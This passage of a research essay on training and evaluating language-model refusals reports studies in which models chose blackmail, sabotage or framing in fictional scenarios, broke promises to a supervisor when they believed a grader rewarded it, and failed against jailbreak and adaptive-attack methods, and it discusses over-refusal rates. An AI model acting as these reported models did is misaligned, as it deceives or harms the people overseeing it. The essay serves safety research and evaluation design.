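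Wang, Qin and colleagues' method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, draws on that knowledge by changing the answers used in training. A stronger model receives a request along with guidelines for thinking about its safety, such as looking at what the user is really asking for. It writes out its reasoning and then an answer. Training leaves the guidelines out of the prompt, so the model being trained has to learn to reason that way without seeing them. In the stop-sign example, the answer would identify the object the user wants to cut down, explain what happens to drivers without it, and then decline.

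The resulting models resisted attacks outside their training data better than models trained on direct refusals. This is the most relevant evidence for refusals, because the tests used disguised harmful requests. But reasoning affects how the model answers as well as what it learns in training. A model that writes a paragraph about the user's purpose has more chances to detect the harm than one that must comply or refuse in its first few words. A developer could separate the two effects by training on the explanations and then making the model answer without writing reasoning first.

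### Better reasons for the same behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested the value of explanations more directly in another set of experiments. They varied the quality of the answers instead of the context around the request, which they had varied in their tool-definition experiment. They again measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone in fictional scenarios.

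The researchers started with about 10,000 training conversations built to resemble the tests. Each gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept only those in which the model behaved well. For a second version, they had the model write its answers under an extra system prompt that told it to think carefully about ethics and established rules, then deleted that prompt before training. The model behaved well in both versions, but in the second it more often discussed its values instead of just ignoring the unethical option.

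In the remaining dataset, a user with an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model has no such temptations itself. The model writes an answer and then rewrites it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
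| Near-copies, with better reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with better reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the final rewriting | not given | 19% |

The comparison between 15% and 3% is the cleanest because both training sets had the same kind of scenario and the same final choice. The sets weren't exactly equal in size, but Kutasov and colleagues found similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 conversations in each. Training on thousands of examples of the right decision therefore helped much less than training on examples that also gave good reasons for it.

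The advice data matched the largest set of near-copies with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. In its last row, almost all the benefit disappeared without the final rewriting, so unusual training topics weren't enough. The rewriting may have changed the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, so this result isolates the effect of explanation less well. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour, where training on near-copies had helped much less.

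Models can also be taught reasons through documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well, few of which resembled the tests. With a large enough set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

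Kutasov and colleagues also found that, in the research-sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the case for context randomization, since training had evidently tied some of the good behaviour to an incidental detail. Varying the name in training would be easy, though they prefer to improve the model's expectations of AI characters in general.

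These tests measure what a model does when its own goal conflicts with ethics. None of them has a user disguising a harmful request, so a model could do much better on them while still complying with a harmful request reworded in the past tense. The experiments support spending part of a refusal training budget on better explanations, but someone would need to repeat them with jailbreaks to find out how much.

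### Rewarding broad traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, describe an experiment at OpenAI that rewarded general traits. They listed 15, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write realistic conversations that test each trait in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants a last-minute software update on hundreds of working robots so that their lights look brighter for visitors. Each conversation has its own marking criteria, and the criteria for this one favour the lowest-risk workable option over a broad update for appearance's sake.

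They trained two models with equal computing power, one on only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data and the other with 5% of that data replaced by trait conversations. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. The evaluations included AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful tasks for agents.

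To check whether overlap between training and test topics explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a version in which the 5% covered only health. That model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. A trait learned in one field can carry over to others, so covering every field is less necessary. Trait-trained models also resisted harmful prompting and harmful fine-tuning better, though they say further work is needed to explain why.

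OpenAI hasn't described the training data in full. In an outside replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) wrote their own conversations and reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on two other open models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to improve those models and that newer models have less room for improvement. Under either explanation, how much such data helps would depend on the model a developer starts with.

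### Putting the three on one budget

These experiments can't be ranked against each other because they measured different things. The selection study counted refusals after training on at most 100 attack prompts, *CHASE* scored harmful answers, and Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail. None of these studies compared variety, search and reasons using the same budget and the same tests.

Such a comparison would be fairly simple to run. Suppose a developer starts three models on the same 2,000 examples, half of them harmless, and adds 1,000 more to each. The first model could get its additional examples in randomly drawn contexts, the second in contexts found by a trained attacker, and the third in the original contexts with carefully reasoned answers. Each addition should contain the same number of harmless requests, and the second model's harmless requests should go through the attacker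 too.

The size of the budget depends on what the developer counts. Reasoned answers are longer than short refusals, so 1,000 of them may use several times as many tokens. A search also uses compute to train the attacker and to generate attacks that fail. Human checking may cost more than the extra tokens or the search, and methods that need few examples require less of it.

The three options can in principle be combined, so it would also be worth testing them together. Including or leaving out each one gives $2^3 = 8$ training mixtures. The most interesting may be searched attacks with reasoned answers, because the model would train on cases where it fails, along with explanations of what it should have noticed. *CHASE* already rewarded explained refusals to some extent, but it also rewarded them in its comparison model, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed.

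### What variety selects for

Varied training weakens rules that work in only some contexts, but the rules that remain may not be the ones the developer wanted. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. These include reward-seeking, where a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

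Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates spread evenly across contexts. A rule that works in only one context gets 1,000 updates if there are 10 contexts, but only 10 if there are 1,000. A strategy that carries over between contexts can benefit from all 10,000 in both cases.

An equation in Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, makes the selection more exact. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is equals

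$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

A trait spreads if the answers that show it tend to become more likely, whether or not the reward was meant to encourage it. With $N$ equally common contexts, this covariance is just the average of the covariances within each context, because training changes the probabilities of answers and not of prompts:

$$\Delta T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cov}_e(\omega, s)$$

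A habit that gains four percentage points in role-play and nothing in three other contexts gains one point overall, a quarter of what it would gain if it gained four points in every context.

Soubki and colleagues showed such a side effect in a small model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. A model that is poor at arithmetic earns more reward by agreeing with such suggestions than by guessing among four options.

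The case for context randomization is that recognising harmful intent works in every context, but so does guessing what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, the two strategies produce the same answers, so adding contexts doesn't distinguish between them.

In CoinRun, researchers could separate two goals by moving the coin. The equivalent here would be training examples on which the grader's scores don't match the developer's intent. But the grader sets the reward, so training on those examples would teach the model to do what the grader rewards rather than what the developer intends. Wang, Yao and colleagues saw a crude form of this when they rewarded stock apologies.

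The argument applies mainly to reinforcement learning, because in supervised fine-tuning the model copies given answers and no live grader scores its output. The argument also assumes that the model can reason about graders and that doing so helps it earn reward. A small model trained to refuse in Welsh and in tables may never develop such a strategy, and the equation doesn't predict how often one will emerge.

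### Telling grader-pleasing from learned intent

Neither a low attack success rate nor good scores on a wide range of benchmarks can distinguish the two strategies. For instance, the gains on 44 of Jagadeesh and colleagues' evaluations could reflect better values, but a model that had become better at guessing what graders look for might also score well on many of them. Their reward-hacking and deception results make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

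Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test the difference by training two copies of a model on synthetic documents about what its grader rewards and what some other authority, such as its users or developers, prefers. The preferences described to one copy are the opposite of those described to the other. Both copies then do the same task. A model that follows its developers' intent should do what it believes they want, while a reward-seeker should do what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues use documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

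They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
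|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was very honest when it believed that honesty would earn reward, so it would have scored well on a test run only under that belief. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to gain influence during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little.

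Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some of the cases where it acts to suit its grader. In targeted tests, two versions of o3 discussed their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to suit it in 39% to 42%.

The effect may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 results also come from one training run, and they don't isolate the effect of variety because later versions had more training of every kind.

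For refusals, a developer could use the same method to test whether context randomization has taught intent. One copy of the trained model would learn from documents that its grader rewards refusing anything in a story, and the other that its grader rewards helping with anything in a story. Both would learn that the developer wants it to judge what the user is asking for. The measure is

$$G = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{grader wants refusal}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{grader wants help})$$

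on harmful and harmless requests set in new stories. If the model follows intent, $G$ should be close to zero for both, with high refusal rates for the harmful requests and low ones for the harmless. If it seeks reward, $G$ should be large. A second pair of copies, with documents about what some other group prefers, would show how much of the change comes from reading about refusals at all.

The developer could test the prediction about variety by comparing $G$ after narrow and varied reinforcement learning, with the same grader and number of updates. If variety lowered attack success and left $G$ near zero, that would be good evidence that the model had learned to respond to intent. If attack success fell but $G$ rose, some of the improvement would last only as long as the model's beliefs about its grader happened to match what the developer wanted.

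## Testing on unseen attacks and on harmless requests

Refusals need a stricter test than the usual one, in which developers hold back random prompts from the collection they trained the model on. Those prompts use the same disguises, languages and conversation structures as the training prompts. A stricter test leaves whole groups of these out of training, then tests the model on them, and also measures how it responds to harmless requests.

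### Leaving out one group at a time

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Sort the attacks into families by how they disguise a request, and list the languages and conversation structures as well.
2. Pick one group, such as role-play, and remove every example of it from the data, including the data used for choosing settings or deciding when to stop training.
3. Top up the training set from the remaining groups so that its size stays the same.
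4. Train the model and test it on the left-out group, using new intents, both harmful and harmless.
5. Repeat with a newly trained model for each group.
6. Train a control on the same number of examples, with the same intents and the same mix of harmful and harmless requests, all in plain form.
7. Train a final model on every group and let attackers adapt to it.

The control is needed because any extra refusal training might lower attack success, whether or not the examples vary. It contains none of the groups, so the same control can be used in every comparison.

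For a left-out group $g$, let $A$ be the attack success rate on that group. The share of the protection that carries over from the other groups is

$$T_g = \frac{A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{without } g}}{A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{with } g}}$$

Suppose role-play attacks succeed 60% of the time against the control, 30% against the model trained without role-play and 10% against the model trained on everything. Then $T_g = 30/50$, so training on the other groups gave 60% of the protection that training on everything gives. A negative value would mean that training on the other groups made role-play attacks more successful.

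With six attack families, six languages and six structures, leaving out one group at a time takes 18 training runs, while leaving out one of each in the same run takes six. The developer can still test each left-out group separately, for instance by writing attacks from the unseen family in a language the model was trained on.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used a similar design for a classifier that detects attempts to extract a system prompt. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training and validation, and kept separate harmless prompts for testing. The classifier caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, though, which probably makes transfer much easier than for refusals that cover many kinds of harm.

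### How training leaks into the test

A new prompt from a known attack family changes the intent but keeps the disguise, so a model that has learned to refuse any request in that disguise will pass the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have learned to do this when it was fine-tuned on past-tense requests.

A test set can also contain many prompts but little variety. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, describes a public set of attack prompts that all contained the same request and differed mainly in the string added to it. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests. This set tests whether a result holds across requests, but all 850 prompts still belong to one family of attacks.

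Different families can also share a source, such as a template or the language model that wrote the prompts. Searching for long shared phrases finds copied text but not a common style, so the test set needs its own generator and some prompts written by people.

Using the same judge to select the training answers and score the test causes a less obvious leak, because the model may have learned to write answers that this judge wrongly accepts. Changing the judge can change the result by itself, since widely used judges define a successful attack differently, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out. Huang and colleagues compared eight judging methods on the same answers. HarmBench's method identified 81% of the real successes, but only 53% of the answers it labelled as successes were real. On that data, it would give an attack success rate of about 34%, compared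 with 22% from human labels.

An error of that size could distort the comparison if the judge is wrong more often for one model than for another. Training can cause this by changing how a model phrases its refusals. Someone should therefore hand-label a sample of answers from both the trained model and the control, without knowing which model produced each answer.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attack prompts shows how a model handles attacks designed for earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success near zero. None of the defences was robust, including three that trained models on examples of attacks on the premise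 that a diverse set would protect against unseen ones.

The leave-out test is still useful because it shows whether variety in training helps with attacks the model hasn't seen. Adaptive testing then shows whether that help is enough against someone who keeps trying. The defender in *CHASE*, for example, resisted several unseen attacks but did much worse against PAIR.

The control should face the same attackers with the same number of attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) keeps the attackers' query budgets fixed when it adds a defence. The attackers should also start over on each model, because prompts tuned to one model will make the other look safer than it is. Once a developer trains on what an attacker has found, that attacker is no longer unseen, so the developer should save at least one for the final test.

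### A 1% failure rate over 100 tries

If a model fails on 1% of tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

A refusal rate of 99% therefore sounds much safer than it may be. But real tries aren't independent, because the same weights produce every answer and some intents are harder for the model than others. If intent $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ on each try, the share of $N$ intents that fail at least once in $n$ tries is

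$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

The average failure rate on a single try is 1% in every column of this table:

| Tries per intent | Every intent fails 1% of the time | A tenth of intents fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% of intents always fail, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 1% |

Zhou and colleagues tested each request in five forms. On average, one form exposed about 53% of the intents that failed in at least one form, and three forms exposed about 85%. Later forms exposed fewer new failures because the same intents kept failing.

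An attacker who adapts can learn something from each refusal about what to change, so the chance of success can rise from one try to the next, and 63% is not an upper limit. A developer should measure the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries instead of calculating the later rates from the first.

The number of answers sampled per prompt also matters. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each jailbreak prompt for harm. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A test that samples one answer per prompt would miss many of those harmful answers.

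One hundred tries without a failure don't establish that the failure rate is below 1%. Even if the tries are independent, a model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$).

### Identical training, different weaknesses

Most studies train one model on the new data and compare it with one other model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much of such a comparison is due to chance. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of text, three times on each. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models.

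Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Chang and colleagues calculated how often each prompt avoided a refusal from each model, then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. In the table, a prompt "reliably" works if it avoids a refusal at least 90% of the time.

| What the two models share, besides safety data | Correlation | A prompt that reliably works on one also does on the other | The best of 91 attack templates is the same |
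|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| The same pretraining text, separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

Repeating pretraining on the same text changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as repeating it on different text. Fixing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, barely reduced this variation. Two runs with the same seed on the same type of hardware produced models whose results correlated at only 0.851, because tiny numerical differences build up during training.

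For three of the pretrained models, Chang and colleagues then replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the supervised stage with the same number from other public datasets, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts equal. The weaknesses of models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.814 earlier for models from different runs with the same safety data. Changing the safety data therefore shifted the models' weaknesses more than rerunning pretraining did, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Non-refusals also fell from 49% to 25%.

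So the choice of safety data matters a great deal, but the shift varied widely between test sets. The correlation across the two sets of safety data was 0.821 on jailbreaks written by people and 0.390 on prompts from WildJailbreak's test set. The original safety data included about 50,000 WildJailbreak training examples, which the replacement left out. Chang and colleagues had already removed test prompts that overlapped with the original safety data, so drawing training and test data from the same source can apparently affect results even when no prompt appears in both.

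The models are small, and the safety-data swap used only one replacement dataset. The main measure counts non-refusals, including some harmless ones. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, their estimate of the average rate across the 150 models fell from 53% to 28%. In their own labels for four of the models, results still agreed more closely within a pretraining run than between runs.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

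Average scores vary between runs too. Chang and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs on the same text and 2.1 points between repeats of safety training. With $b$ pretrained models and $k$ safety-training runs on each, the standard error of the average is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.7^2}{b} + \frac{2.1^2}{bk}}.$$

The error is 3.4 points with one model. Using four safety-training runs on one pretrained model reduces it only to 2.9, while using one run on each of three pretrained models reduces it to 2.0. When the researchers compared two pretraining collections using a single model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the ranking they got from all the models.

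A developer who compares varied and plain safety data on the same pretrained model is in a better position. The 2.7 points affect both sides and should mostly cancel, provided that the pretrained model doesn't suit one dataset better than the other. That leaves an error of $2.1\sqrt{2/k}$ in the difference:

| Safety-training runs for each dataset | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference clearly beyond chance |
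|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 9 | 1.0 point | 1.9 points |

Three runs per dataset seems a sensible minimum based on these numbers, though they come from 1-billion-parameter models and would need re-estimating for others. A 30-point gap can be confirmed with fewer than nine runs, but a two-point gap between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. Running the six-run plan above three times would take 18 runs, plus three for the control and three for the final model. To show that a dataset helps models in general, the developer would also have to repeat the comparison on several pretrained models.

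The spread in attack success between runs is worth reporting alongside the average. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) averages three runs for each version of a method that trains an attacker and a defender together. Removing any part of the method raised average attack success and tended to make it vary more between runs.

### Measuring what the refusals cost

XSTest is still the standard over-refusal test, but it's becoming too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 harmless prompts from over-refusal benchmarks and found the older benchmarks close to saturated. OR-Bench, a larger successor, still separates models. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), 21 models had over-refusal rates on OR-Bench ranging from 0.26% to 40.7%.

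Across those 21 models, over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests were almost uncorrelated ($r = -0.03$). The researchers conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability. That conclusion is too strong, because with only 21 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The models also differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that a developer can make one model refuse more harmful requests without making it refuse more harmless ones.

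A simple count of refusals can make a model look worse or better than it is. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a classifier counted answers from Anthropic's models as compliance when they had directed the user to support services. With harmless requests, the opposite mistake is to count a vague answer as help. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale that places partial answers lacking key details between full help and a plain refusal.

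General benchmarks can also miss refusals that happen only in certain contexts, as XSTest did with the WildJailbreak model trained without harmless examples. Every context used in training therefore needs its own harmless test requests. That includes system prompts, since *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that changing the system prompt noticeably changed over-refusal in models that take spoken input.

The developer should then test general abilities, including mathematics, science and following instructions, because refusal training can damage one without affecting another. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports a general-knowledge score alongside XSTest for this reason.

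Finally, developers need to compare each context before and after training, because the average can improve even when some contexts get worse, as Amharic did for Olmo 3 7B. Some declines will be due to chance. If a developer tests 60 contexts at the usual 5% significance level, about three will show a significant change even if training did nothing. Testing with new prompts and repeating the training run can show which declines are real.

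### A safer model against a more helpful one

A table in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 compares the model's responses without a system prompt to those on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. For each setting, it gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer and the share of harmless requests that were refused.

| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmless refused, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Harmless refused, claude.ai |
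|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |

Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 is safer and Fable 5.1 is more helpful. To choose between them, suppose that a share $q$ of sensitive requests is harmful and that one harmful answer is as bad as $k$ needless refusals. With $h$ for the rate of harmful answers and $o$ for the rate of needless refusals, the expected cost per request is

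$$qkh + (1-q)o.$$

The two models cost the same when

$$k\,\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.59 - 0}{5.33 - 3.33} \approx 0.295.$$

If 1% of the requests are harmful, Sonnet 5 is the better choice when a harmful answer is more than about 29 times as bad as a needless refusal. If 10% are harmful, the threshold falls to about 2.7 times. Someone running a service that answers questions about dangerous chemicals would probably choose Sonnet 5, but someone running one that helps people format spreadsheets might not.

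A single value of $k$ is crude because harmful answers differ in seriousness. Anthropic grades strictly, and some of Fable 5.1's failing answers discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The test requests also aren't a sample of real traffic, so a developer would need to estimate $q$ separately.

On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 does better on both measures, so there is no tradeoff to weigh. The system prompt reversed the safety ranking, which testing in only one context would not have shown.

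### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic tests single requests in 16 policy areas, with and without the system prompt, and simulated conversations in which another Claude model plays a user with a harmful aim. On child safety without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. On claude.ai, it behaved appropriately throughout every conversation. Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and that it was somewhat more easily swayed than Claude Mythos 5 when a request was framed as, for example, an academic or historical exercise.

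Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had already reported weaker responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed this, but businesses that use the models with their own system prompts may not get the same protection.

Anthropic also lets an attacker model adapt over up to 400 calls, going back to an earlier point in the conversation when an approach fails. This test covers cyberattacks. It includes the extra safeguards around the model, so it doesn't show how much of the resistance comes from refusal training.

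OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to a test of generalization. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, and half of the fixed attack prompts came from an attacker model that had generated none of the training data. In a second test, held-out attackers adapted over several turns, and Astra got credit only if it resisted all $n$ attempts. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI calls this promising evidence of generalization because these attackers were quite different from those used in training. However, holding out an attacker isn't quite the same as holding out a family of attacks, because two attackers can find the same disguise.

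The comparison with earlier models on the fixed prompts is biased in Astra's favour, because OpenAI's attackers wrote those prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 should be expected to score lower. Even an old model retrained from scratch would probably score better than the original. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the prompts that worked best on one model worked about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run on the same text.

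OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer legitimate ones. But in their sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks, neither company gives refusal rates for harmless requests written in the forms that attackers use. Neither follows the same intents across contexts, so readers can't work out group accuracy. The sections also don't report how results vary between training runs, and neither company compares its model with a control trained on plain examples. Because the sections don't list the contexts used in safety training, outsiders can't tell which of the tested languages and conversation structures were new to each model.
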